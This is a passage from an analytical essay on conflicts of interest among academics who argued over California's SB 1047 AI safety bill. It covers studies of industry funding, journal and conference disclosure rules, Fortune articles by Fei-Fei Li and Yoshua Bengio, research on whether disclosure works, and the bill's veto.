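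The 97 percent figure leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose histories were unclear, and including them lowers the documented share to 65 percent. The known cases probably overstate how common ties are, because a single award on a web page was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required a reasonably full CV. The wider count also treats a student's summer internship the same as a recent consultancy.

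The figures also don't suggest that companies were singling out ethics researchers. Of all 83 AI professors whose funding was known, 48 (58 percent) had received company money, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics. Companies may simply have wanted to support AI research, including work by people who also wrote about ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla also examined articles in Nature and Science on the social effects of AI. Ten of the 17 position papers they found had at least one author with a past or present tie to one of the companies. They did not compare the arguments in those ten papers with those in the other seven, so the result shows that people with company ties help lead the public discussion, but not that they are gentler on companies.

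They wrote that they could not prove any company meant to influence academia, that they were not questioning individual researchers' integrity, and that four elite universities do not represent all academics. They worried that researchers who need money will adjust their questions to suit funders, and may come to share their outlook through long contact.

The tobacco industry shows how this can happen without anyone changing an honest opinion. Its research council funded much good science, but mostly on subjects unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and it refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Grantees could report exactly what they found while the research as a whole left out the most important question. Historians know the industry's motives because lawsuits exposed its internal documents, but no comparable collection exists for AI companies or safety funders.

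Several of the people who argued over SB 1047 taught at Stanford or Berkeley, which the study covered. Among professors with known funding, 20 of 36 at Stanford and 18 of 45 at Berkeley had received money from the companies. Such grants were thus common in the departments of both academic opponents and supporters, so working in one of those departments can't explain why Russell backed the bill and his Berkeley colleague Ion Stoica opposed it.

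*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) reports an automated search of 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15 and 20 percent of the papers with only academic affiliations named a company in their acknowledgements, with no clear trend. The share of papers with both academic and company authors grew by 3.6 percentage points a year.

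This share is much lower than Abdalla and Abdalla's 52 percent, partly because the two studies measured different things. Abdalla and Abdalla count a professor who won one Google award as funded for the rest of her career, while Hagendorff and Meding count a paper only if it names a company. Their method could also miss a company job that an author left out. A search for "Google" may also find papers that thank a colleague there, not just papers that acknowledge a grant.

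In their one comparison of content, they searched for terms connected with social impact and found them at least as often in company papers as in academic ones. This counts against the simple view that companies avoid the subject. But a paper can mention fairness to praise a product, so a word count can't show whether company researchers were less critical.

Some academics depend on companies without taking any money from them. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) studied 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language technology. It found that 87 used at least one pretrained model, including 43 of the 50 papers with only academic authors, and that companies had produced nearly all such models. Even without shares or a grant, a researcher who relies on these models has a reason to want companies to keep releasing them. The Californian academics who opposed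 SB 1047 openly said they wanted this.

Aitken and colleagues stressed that they had not proved that companies had captured the field. They thought proof would require either evidence of intent or some way of knowing what academics would have done without company money. A researcher could compare academics who narrowly won a grant with others who narrowly missed it, and follow what both groups said about regulation. The two groups would probably have started with similar views, so a later difference would suggest that the grant had influenced the winners. A survey of who has company money can't show whether the money changed academics' views or whether those who already held such views were more likely to receive it.

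### Sponsors and conclusions in medicine

Medicine has better evidence because many drug researchers study similar questions and declare who paid for their trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. The review covered 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored research reached favourable overall conclusions about 1.34 times as often as other research.

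*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* makes a narrower comparison, among 409 trials that all had some company funding. The sponsor's product was favoured in 92 percent of the trials funded only by companies and 80 percent of those that also had other funders. The published odds ratio of 2.9 makes the gap sound larger than it is, because it compares odds rather than percentages.

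Neither result proves that sponsors changed what researchers concluded. A company may fund a trial alone when it is most confident in the drug, which would produce more favourable results even if everyone involved was scrupulous. Successful trials may also attract more citations. But a sponsor can influence a result without anyone lying, for instance by testing its drug against a weak alternative.

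Medical guidelines are a closer parallel to SB 1047, since their authors weigh evidence and advise others what to do. The article on trustworthy guidelines cites a 2020 review that compared recommendations by authors with and without conflicts of interest. Favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as common when authors had conflicts, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69. The data were therefore compatible with a large effect, no effect, or a small effect in the other direction.

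The invented expert who opposes 80 percent of bad bills and 20 percent of good ones can show what such a number would mean for a legislator. Without a stake, he opposes half of all bills. If a stake decides his position in a fraction *s* of cases, he opposes

0.5 × (1 − *s*) + *s* = 0.5 × (1 + *s*)

of them, or 1 + *s* times as many as before. A ratio of 1.26 would mean that the stake decided about one case in four. His opposition should then raise the legislator's estimate that a bill is bad from 50 percent to 68 percent, instead of to 80. At the top of the confidence interval it should raise the estimate only to 56 percent, while at the bottom there would be no reason to discount his opposition at all.

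This calculation makes the doubtful assumptions that the whole difference comes from influence and that advice on AI bills resembles advice on medical treatment. Still, the calculation suggests that a conflict of the size found in medicine would be a reason to trust an expert less, but not to ignore them.

Experts' assurances that funding doesn't influence them are weak evidence. Hagendorff and Meding cite research in which doctors who denied that gifts or payments affected them were influenced anyway.

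### The bioweapons papers

All these studies concern companies. In 2023 a pseudonymous critic tried to make a similar case against Open Philanthropy, using research on whether open-weight models would help people make biological weapons. A policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, had argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The critic followed every one of its citations on biological risk.

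Some of the citations were to general background, and others were to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic based on data that were not public. Only two were to research papers directly about the risk from language models. One was speculative and called for experiments. The other described an experiment in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about pandemics, but no comparison group used an ordinary search engine, so it could not show whether chatbots added anything to what the students could have found online.

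The critic then listed grants from Open Philanthropy to people and groups behind this literature. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that employed two of the student experiment's authors, had received about $1.4 million. The Centre for the Governance of AI had received at least $5 million, and the Center for AI Safety, which had also cited the experiment, at least $4 million. With two smaller grants, the listed sums total about $11 million.

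The critic saw two possible explanations for this. Open Philanthropy might have paid for honest research that happened to lack a proper comparison, and later papers then cited it too confidently. Or it might have got what it wanted, which was science good enough for a footnote in a paper against open models. The critic suspected the second but did not claim to have proved it.

A researcher who co-wrote a later SecureBio paper, which had the same gap, accepted part of the criticism. The researcher agreed that a group using Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered and rejected one. The researcher also conceded that the paper did not establish that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but maintained that more capable models would raise that risk because they could act as cheap expert tutors.

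This concession supports the complaint about method more than the complaint about funding. Researchers without a grant from Open Philanthropy also run studies with poor controls. To show that the funding mattered, the critic needed to compare these papers with similar ones that had other funders, but did not.

As a counterexample, a reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded research which concluded that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that restricting access to models would do little to reduce it. The critic had separately praised a paper arguing that the practical work of developing a weapon was a much greater obstacle than the knowledge. That paper came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had also funded.

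These cases show that a grantee could reach a conclusion inconvenient for the funder's supposed agenda, but not how often this happened or whether it affected anyone's next grant. The inconvenient research seems to have had little influence on the policy paper, which relied on more alarming work. If there was a bias, it may have entered when people chose which studies to cite and discuss, not when Open Philanthropy chose which to fund.

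An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy offered a similar explanation. In a year and a half there, the employee could recall only one project the funder had requested, and thought researchers chose topics because the AI safety community found them interesting. The employee also benefited from the funder's money, so this is useful testimony about how the grants worked but not independent evidence.

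Open Philanthropy's later grant to SecureBio, $37,000 in March 2025, was for measuring how groups of human experts performed on SecureBio's virology test, so that readers could put AI models' scores in context. The grant did not supply the search-engine group missing from 2023. But the expert groups might have done better than the models and made the models look less alarming, so a funder interested only in frightening results would have had little reason to pay for the comparison.

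## What had to be disclosed, and what was

Fei-Fei Li argued against SB 1047 in a Fortune article that did not name World Labs. She would have had to name it if she had made her case in a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Academics also argued about the bill in open letters and at hearings, which had different disclosure rules or none. Some rules required professors to report their ties to a dean or an editor, who did not have to pass the information on. That does not count as disclosure here, because it does not inform the audience.

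### Journals and conferences

Medical journals have some of the fullest rules. Many follow *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, a standard written by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In the committee's view, the ties most likely to damage a journal's credibility are jobs, consultancies, shares, fees, patents and paid expert testimony, but it accepts that other interests can create conflicts. It leaves readers to decide whether a tie matters, and says they need full information to do so.

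Science, which publishes research from every field, introduced public disclosure in stages. The Scientist's *Journals 'Fess Up to Authors' Financial Conflicts* reported that Science had started to require a short statement of all funding that could be printed with the article. The journal also collected declarations of authors' financial interests at the time, but was still considering a policy on publishing them. By 2024 it asked authors about affiliations, funding and financial or management roles that others might see as sources of bias, and it printed competing interests at the end of an article.

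Machine learning researchers started disclosing conflicts of interest later. Hagendorff and Meding searched more than 10,000 conference papers from before 2020 and found only three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Their search would have missed statements headed "competing interests", but there were probably few of those.

By 2020, NeurIPS required authors to disclose who had supported the work during the previous 36 months, including charities and private foundations as well as companies, and what other financial relationships might seem to have influenced it. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* and this year's handbook, NeurIPS (2026), contain almost the same questions, so an author in 2024 would have faced them too. The handbook tells authors to list relevant relationships "regardless of the amount of compensation".

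Authors add their answers after a paper has been accepted, so readers of the published version can see them but reviewers can't.

These questions would have required academics on both sides of SB 1047 to disclose ties if they had written a paper about the bill in August 2024. Li would have had to list World Labs, but probably not a16z, because NeurIPS asks about an author's own financial relationships and not about her company's investors. Stuart Russell would have had to list Open Philanthropy, whose grant to his centre was still running. Yoshua Bengio might not have had to list his 2017 grant, which had ended about three years earlier.

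The *Funding sources disclosure* rule at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, also covers 36 months and includes nonprofit grants. It tells authors to list a relationship if they are in doubt, and says that a disclosure "does not indicate a bias". That assurance matters because authors have a reason to leave things out if they expect readers to treat a disclosure as an admission of bias.

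The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* would have suited the dispute over SB 1047 better than any of these rules. It covers money from any group with a "financial, ideological, or political stake" in an article. Authors must also disclose paid and unpaid posts as officers or directors of relevant nonprofits, along with the ties of their partners and close relatives. Open Philanthropy would count as an interested party under this policy even if it stood to gain no money from the bill.

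The association urges economists to follow the same principles outside its journals, including in newspaper articles and testimony to legislators. It cannot require them to do so, and its guidance does not cover computer scientists. Still, the guidance shows that a profession can expect the same disclosure from its members wherever they speak.

### Newspapers and magazines

Opinion editors differ over whether a writer with a conflict of interest should disclose it or avoid the subject. *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* tells writers to "avoid any conflict of interest or the appearance of such conflict". Read literally, this would have stopped Li, and perhaps Russell, from writing about SB 1047. Education Week's *Opinion Submission Guidelines* instead say that "all potential conflicts of interest must be disclosed". The Washington Examiner tells writers not to propose a topic on which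 they have an undisclosed conflict.

These are current guidelines, and the wording may have been different in 2024. In each case, the editor depends on the writer to disclose any ties, and the public sees only what the editor prints. The New York Times asks contributors to explain the professional or personal background that connects them to their argument, and a full answer should reveal any relevant tie to a company.

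In its public guide to pitching freelance stories, Fortune (2021) asks writers what access they have to the companies or people they plan to cover, but does not mention financial interests. The guide is mainly for reporters, and the commentary editor may have had a separate rule. It is therefore unclear whether Li's article broke any of the magazine's rules and, if it did, whether she failed to tell the editors about her company or they decided not to print the disclosure.

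### Letters, hearings and lobbying registers

An open letter usually has no editor to ask about conflicts of interest, so the organisers decide what signers must disclose. Several professors gave only their university posts on the veto letter, and the people who wrote the supporters' letter also signed with theirs. No outside rule required either group to disclose more.

Witnesses before the US House of Representatives face a stricter rule, known as "Truth in Testimony". Those from outside government must submit a CV and list any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments related to the hearing. Since 2021 they have also had to say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee publishes their answers. The rule still has large gaps, because witnesses do not have to disclose shares or grants from private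 foundations.

California's legislature does not appear to have had a rule like the House's when it considered SB 1047. Under such a rule, Dan Hendrycks, who testified for the bill before Gray Swan launched, would probably have had to mention the company.

California requires paid lobbyists to register with the state. Broadly, the law covers people who earn at least $2,000 in a month for communicating directly with officials about legislation, and employees whose main duties are to do so. Their employers file quarterly reports, which are public online, on their spending and the bills they tried to influence. The law treats the governor's decision to sign or veto a bill as part of the legislative process, so it also covers people paid to lobby him.

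A professor who writes an article on her own initiative is not a lobbyist under this law, even if she runs a company. The register can therefore show that a16z or the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund paid someone to lobby on a bill, but not that a16z had invested in Li's company or that Open Philanthropy had funded Russell's centre. These investment and funding ties mattered most in the charges against academics.

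### What the universities ask

Universities often know more about professors' outside work than the public does. Stanford, where Li is a professor, allows full-time faculty up to 13 days of consulting per quarter and requires them to report their outside interests every year. The University of California, which employs Russell and Ion Stoica, allows most professors 39 days of outside professional work per academic year. They need prior approval for some activities, including founding or managing a company.

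These rules exist mainly to protect teaching and research. They let a dean notice when a professor is neglecting her students to work for a company, or when the professor's own company might benefit from experiments in her laboratory. They do not cover what the professor should disclose in a magazine article.

The public seldom sees the reports. Stanford is a private university and can keep them confidential. UC is public, so journalists can request records under state law. Some UC researchers with private sponsors must also declare any personal financial interest in the sponsor on a public form. But a legislator's aide who received a professor's letter in the last weeks of a session would have had little time to request the professor's records.

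Nothing suggests that Li broke Stanford's rules, but a professor can follow her university's rules without telling readers of her opinion article about her business interests. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, a profile published after World Labs announced its funding, said that she was on temporary leave from her professorship but still oversaw Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

### Two author notes in Fortune

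Fortune's note on 6 August 2024 described Li as "a computer scientist who is widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI.'" It did not mention Stanford or World Labs. In her article, Li asked how "we" would train future AI leaders if "our institutions" lost access to models, so readers could tell that she taught at a university, but not that she had founded a company.

The note published with Bengio's reply nine days later was much fuller. It listed his professorship, his post at Mila and his Turing Award, and said that the office of Scott Wiener, "who introduced SB 1047", had facilitated the article. "Facilitated" might mean anything from passing on an email address to helping with a draft. The note did not mention Open Philanthropy's grants to Mila.

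Fortune may have disclosed Bengio's tie and not Li's because its commentary editor knew only about the first, which is a simpler explanation than a higher standard for the bill's supporter. If Wiener's staff sent Bengio's article to Fortune, the editor knew about their part in it without asking. To learn about Li's company, World Labs, the editor would have had to ask her or remember the news. The two ties also differ in kind, since the note on Bengio was about how his article reached the magazine and a note on World Labs would have been about what Li might gain.

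Fortune had the information, however, because Goldman had reported it in May. Her newsletter also mentioned Li's tie to Radical Ventures, which Li's critics largely overlooked. Li had become a scientific partner in 2023 at the venture capital firm, which invested in her startup, World Labs, and had also funded Cohere, a developer of large language models. Cohere might one day have trained a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover, which World Labs was less likely to do. It is unclear whether Li had a financial share in the firm's investments.

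Li may have had good reason not to name a16z, because World Labs had not yet announced its funding and founders often agree with investors to keep such news private. But she could have said that she was building an AI company without naming its investors. A short note to that effect would have answered most of the complaint. Another author's commentary about competition from OpenAI, which Fortune linked below Li's article, included such a note in its headline with the words "I run one", meaning an AI startup.

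Both articles ended with Fortune's standard statement that the opinions were solely the authors'. This statement protects the magazine but does not help readers decide how much to trust the author.

By the end of 2024, Fortune's flattering profile of Li listed her affiliation as World Labs and named a16z first among its investors. Readers of her argument about legislation had lacked this information.

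### One group of authors in two places

A second case allows a closer comparison, because many of the same people wrote two versions of an argument for outlets with different disclosure rules. In September 2024, the month of the veto, seventeen researchers, including Li and Stoica, published a short online article, *A Path for Science‑ and Evidence‑based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopted what they called highly committal policy.

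The article mattered to the dispute over SB 1047 because critics often said the bill rested on speculation. Transformer noted a "sudden uptick" in calls for evidence-based policy and read them as implying that SB 1047 was not based on evidence. But *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did ask governments to act. Its five priorities included better monitoring of harm after systems are released and more transparency about how companies design and develop AI.

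The article's first version listed the authors' universities but not their companies. In October 2024 they added a statement that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the article expressed only their personal views. They did not say who had these affiliations or with which companies.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made the complaint about disclosure in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which is mostly about a different problem. They argue that a government that waits for strong evidence may never get it, because companies choose what to reveal about their systems and some harms are hard to measure in advance. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar demands for proof to delay regulation.

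Their solution is to separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models would be substantive, while registration, risk assessments and incident reports are part of process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. SB 1047 contained both kinds, because it required safety plans and audits but also forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

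Casper and colleagues cited the online article as an example of industry's influence on the debate. They wrote that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed company affiliations, that this violated ethical standards for research, and that the ties were "conveniently hidden". The table compares the ties they identified with those listed at the end of a later article by the group, published in Science in July 2025.

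| Author | Tie identified by Casper and colleagues | Entry in Science, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-founder of World Labs | At World Labs |
| Joelle Pineau | Vice president of AI research at Meta | None |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Co-founder of :probabl | None |
| Ion Stoica | Co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale | Executive chairman of both |
| Percy Liang | Co-founder of Together AI | At Together AI and three other companies; adviser to two more |

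Pineau is probably absent from the list because she had left Meta at the end of May 2025, after announcing her departure in April and two months before the Science article came out. She was still a Meta executive when the online article appeared, and NeurIPS's 36-month rule would have covered the post in both years. The list in Science did include at least one past tie, another author Yejin Choi's former consultancy with a nonprofit AI institute.

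Varoquaux's case is less clear. He co-founded a company, but neither article says whether he still held a post or shares in it. The company supports scikit-learn, a free machine-learning toolkit far removed from frontier models, so he or the journal may have thought the connection irrelevant.

The Science list also suggests that the critics undercounted. It gives company ties for four more of the original seventeen authors: Choi, Sanjeev Arora, Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song. With Pineau and Varoquaux, that makes nine of the seventeen. Some of these ties may have begun after September 2024, but Song founded her company, Oasis Labs, in 2018.

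Even the fuller list includes only that Li "is at" World Labs and leaves out that she founded and runs it. It also doesn't name the company's investors, so a legislator would have needed to look up a16z's investment to see the connection with the fight over SB 1047.

### Whether the five had hidden anything

The ties were real, and the online article did not disclose them, but the authors may not have been trying to hide them. Pineau's job at Meta and Stoica's at Databricks were well known among AI researchers, so leaving them out would have been a poor way to conceal them. The authors may have followed the academic habit of signing with a university.

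The online article was also probably not subject to a binding rule. Stanford Law School's website lists it as a blog post, and journal standards do not govern blogs. Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that a policymaker might read the article differently if she knew about the ties. Researchers may know who works for Meta, but the article was written for people outside the field.

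The October statement disclosed that some authors had other affiliations, but not which authors. Such a reader could only become slightly more suspicious of all seventeen, which was unfair to any author who had no company.

None of the five appears to have replied publicly to the accusation. The Science article cites Casper and colleagues' paper for the point that people have sometimes misused evidence-based policy, but does not discuss the complaint about disclosure. Casper and colleagues thanked two of the original authors, Rishi Bommasani and Song, for discussions.

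The authors gave only a general warning on their own website but a detailed list of competing interests in Science. The journal's rule is probably the main reason for the difference, since Science would have asked for competing interests even if nobody had complained. The criticism may also have made the authors more thorough.

The article had also changed. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy* presents it as a call for governments to help scientists reach consensus. The article had twenty authors, including the two people who had led Governor Newsom's expert group with Li. It recommended that governments require large AI companies to publish more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Several of these measures resemble the process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted.

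This makes it harder to argue that company ties led the group to oppose regulation. Someone with a stake in a large developer would have little financial reason to recommend that it reveal more. But three of the authors had posts at Virtue AI, which sells tools for securing and testing AI systems and might gain customers if governments encouraged testing. Dan Hendrycks's critics had raised the same concern about Gray Swan. Nobody has shown that a financial interest influenced the recommendations in either case.

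The two groups also still disagreed on a point relevant to SB 1047. The Science paper warned against relying entirely on computing power or cost to decide which developers a rule should cover. Casper and colleagues defended such thresholds for process rules, arguing that a badly placed one would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. Readers can assess that argument without knowing who employs either group.

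The article in Science says that independent research may deserve more trust because it is free of commercial incentives, and that outside testers should disclose whether developers pay them. By that standard, the online article should have named its authors' companies from the start.

### What the critics said about themselves

Casper and colleagues listed their affiliations as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Mila, and their acknowledgements named no funder. They may have had no specific funding for the paper, but they did not say so in a statement of the kind that NeurIPS and the American Economic Association ask for.

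Two of them also had links to institutions on the supporters' side of the SB 1047 dispute. According to AI Frontiers' *Stephen Casper*, Casper had worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, before his doctorate. David Krueger was at Mila, Bengio's institute. Open Philanthropy had funded both. These links are more distant than running a company, and there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy's money paid for the paper.

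In April 2025 Casper made the same argument for general readers in *Smokescreen*, published in AI Frontiers. The magazine is a publication of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047. His biography in the magazine mentions his work with Russell's centre and so gives more of his background than the paper did.

The complaint against the online article is still as strong, because the five ties exist no matter who points them out. But a disclosure rule that covered only ties to companies would not have satisfied both sides, because a reader who wanted to know about Li's investors might also have wanted to know whether a safety funder had supported her critics.

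### Whether disclosure works

Disclosure seems like an obvious improvement because readers who know about a tie can allow for it. The psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others examined the jar closely and advised them. The estimators always earned more for accurate guesses.

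The researchers paid one group of advisers according to how accurate the estimators were. These advisers suggested an average of about $16.50 for a jar. A second group earned more when the estimators guessed high, but the estimators did not know this. These advisers suggested an average of about $20. A third group had the same incentive, and the estimators knew about it. This group suggested about $24.

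The estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by around $6 instead of around $3, but this did not make up for the advisers' greater exaggeration. Their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 for those who didn't know. They also earned less, while their advisers earned more.

The researchers had two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects people to discount what he says may exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel that he has done his duty by giving a warning, which leaves him freer to mislead. Hagendorff and Meding wanted conferences to require disclosure, though they note in their summary of this work that it can sometimes even increase trust, because it makes the adviser seem honest.

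The effect of a conflict of interest depends heavily on what the reader knows about it. If the hypothetical expert's shares decide his position half the time, a legislator who doesn't know about the shares ends up 80 percent sure, instead of 60, that a bill the expert opposes is bad.

Suppose he now discloses the shares, feels freer, and lets the shares decide nine times in ten. The correct estimate falls to about 52 percent. If she assumes the shares affect him only as much as they did before, she will settle on 60 percent, which is 8 points too high. If she ignores the disclosure, she will stay at 80 percent, which is 28 points too high. Disclosure therefore helps her if she takes it into account, even though it makes him more biased.

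Real readers do so only sometimes. In a 2012 study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in the funder named. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had. The doctors had plainly noticed the funding, but they marked down company-funded trials with sound methods as well as those with poor ones.

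In a trial that Leslie John and colleagues published in 2019, a medical journal sent out about 1,480 manuscripts for review and randomly decided which reviewers would see the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. Reviewers who saw the statements gave much the same ratings as those who did not. They may have judged the methods on their merits, or they may not have known how to adjust for a conflict. Legislators have less technical knowledge than these reviewers and would find the adjustment even harder.

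Having to disclose a conflict of interest can also lead people to avoid it. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict avoided it more often if they would have to disclose it. The advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice. Hendrycks's decision to give up his Gray Swan shares fits the 2014 finding, since he made it soon after the company became publicly known.

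Unlike the coin advisers, professors writing about SB 1047 also had reputations to protect and opponents eager to expose exaggeration. Their readers could compare several experts and check some claims against the bill. These differences should weaken the harmful effects of disclosure, although nobody has tested that with academics arguing about AI legislation.

A useful disclosure note would have to be specific enough for a reader to act on. "Several authors have unlisted affiliations" is too vague, and a list of every grant and consultancy in a long career would make the relevant one hard to find. It would have been enough for Li's article to say in one sentence that she had founded an AI company backed by investors who opposed the bill, and for Russell's letter to say that a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe was funding his research centre.

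## What the charges did to trust between the two sides

The charges may mostly have expressed a distrust among AI researchers that existed before anyone wrote about Li's company or Russell's grants. Even if the charges made these researchers trust each other less, that would not show that they changed any votes on SB 1047 or affected Governor Newsom's decision to veto it.

### Distrust before and after the summer of 2024

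Some of the distrust existed before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In 2023, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico they feared that safety funders were drawing Congress towards the wrong problems. The pseudonymous critique of the bioweapons papers also appeared that year.

Researchers also disagreed deeply about AI itself. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who had written with Li on evidence-based policy, described the division in a position paper, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Bommasani (2025) wrote that some experts expected AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others expected an important but normal technology. A researcher who thinks a catastrophe may be a few years away will struggle to see why an informed colleague opposes a safety bill, and can easily attribute the opposition to the colleague's investors. An opponent who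 thinks the catastrophe is science fiction can just as easily attribute a supporter's views to his grants. Disagreements this wide would probably have led to some charges about funding even among people who had trusted each other.

There are also signs that the fight made relations worse. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* blamed "trolls" for trying to discredit Dan Hendrycks's lobbying by turning his equity into a "conflict of interest". Supporters who saw only trolling could easily have missed the reasonable part of the charge, which was that he had campaigned for months before Gray Swan became public. The charge seems to have lowered supporters' trust in the accusers more than their trust in Hendrycks.

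The winners did little to calm the dispute. Roll Call quoted a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen thanking Newsom for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". At a Fortune conference in December 2024, Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song worried about the kind of fragmentation in the AI community that the fight over SB 1047 had brought out, according to Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. Song's account is useful because she knew researchers in both camps, but Brice does not report that she blamed the funding charges, and people could also have fallen out over the bill's contents.

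A survey could help separate these explanations. Bommasani mentions a 2022 survey that asked language-technology researchers about controversies in their field, including industry's influence on it. That survey came two years too early to show the charges' effects, but its questions could serve as a baseline. He also proposes that NeurIPS hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference.

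The same approach would work for trust. Someone could have asked researchers in the spring of 2024, and again a year later, how much they trusted prominent colleagues to give honest advice on legislation. If trust had fallen mainly among those who had heard the charges, the charges would be the more likely cause.

Public polls from the time didn't measure trust in the professors. A YouGov poll in September 2024 found that nearly 80 percent of American voters supported the bill, but most of them had probably never heard of Gray Swan or World Labs.

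### Votes and the veto

Of the main charges, the one against Hendrycks had the best chance of changing votes in the legislature. Pirate Wires published it in July, between the Senate's two votes on the bill. One senator voted against the bill the first time, and nine did the second time.

By August, large companies and prominent Democrats in Congress had also come out against the bill. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024), published in Politico, reported that Zoe Lofgren personally contacted state legislators before a key vote to urge them to reject it. This pressure explains eight extra votes better than a magazine article about shares that Hendrycks had already given up. White and Korte's account of the bill's defeat does not mention him.

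Most of the published attacks on Li came after the veto, so they can't have influenced it. If Newsom already knew about a16z's investment in her company, he still trusted her enough to name her to his expert group on the day of the veto.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto did not concern anyone's funding. White and Korte's sources suggested other reasons. The investor Kim-Mai Cutler said Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind the largest swings in California's income tax revenue. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, pointed to the risk of angering technology donors before a possible run for president. Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, replied that the governor rejected a "friend-or-enemy framing" of the industry and had signed numerous other AI bills that month.

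Cutler and Stewart were inferring a motive from an interest, as the professors' critics had done, so their claims need the same caution. The economic half of the explanation has some direct support. Newsom had told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that month that California dominated AI and that he did not want to lose "that competitiveness".

The quarrel may still have made SB 1047 look more troublesome to sign. Days before the veto, Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). But he was talking about the interest in the bill, and the academic dispute was a small part of that. Facebook and Google alone had spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of the year, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. There is no good evidence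 that the charges against professors decided the votes or the veto.

### The accusations of October 2025

By October 2025, accusations about funding and motives had spread from individual experts to much of the AI safety movement. That month David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", spreading fear to obtain laws that would benefit it and burden smaller startups with paperwork. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, objected that a company with such a strategy would probably not make an enemy of the federal government.

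That same week Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained why the company had sent subpoenas to nonprofits. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI for straying from its nonprofit mission, and several groups had also opposed its plans to restructure. Kwon said this raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination".

OpenAI subpoenaed seven nonprofits, including Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 and had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. OpenAI wanted the groups' communications about Musk and about Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. It also asked Encode for communications about its support for SB 53, Wiener's new bill.

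Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety nonprofit that did not receive a subpoena, said that OpenAI was trying to silence its critics. He denied that the critics were working for Musk, since much of the safety community also criticised Musk's AI company. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career.

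Zeff does not name an academic among the targets, but professors had publicly backed SB 53, and any emails they had exchanged with Encode about the bill might have fallen within OpenAI's request. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups. Academics who worked with those groups may have become more careful too, though Zeff does not report that any did. A professor accused of a conflict of interest in 2024 could ignore the accusation if she was willing to bear the embarrassment, whereas anyone who receives a subpoena has to comply or fight it in court.

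### The objection to Li's expert group

Newsom's decision to put Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in charge of an expert group led to an unusually direct public exchange about conflicts of interest. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, which had backed SB 1047, told White and Korte that it was "ironic" to put outspoken opponents of the bill in charge of designing safety guardrails, and that she doubted anything meaningful would come of it. Other supporters pointed out that Li had an AI startup.

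Li replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without "the experts who are building in AI", including people from universities and startups. She said that if their presence was a conflict of interest, so was the presence of leaders from large technology companies, who had always had "the biggest seat at the table".

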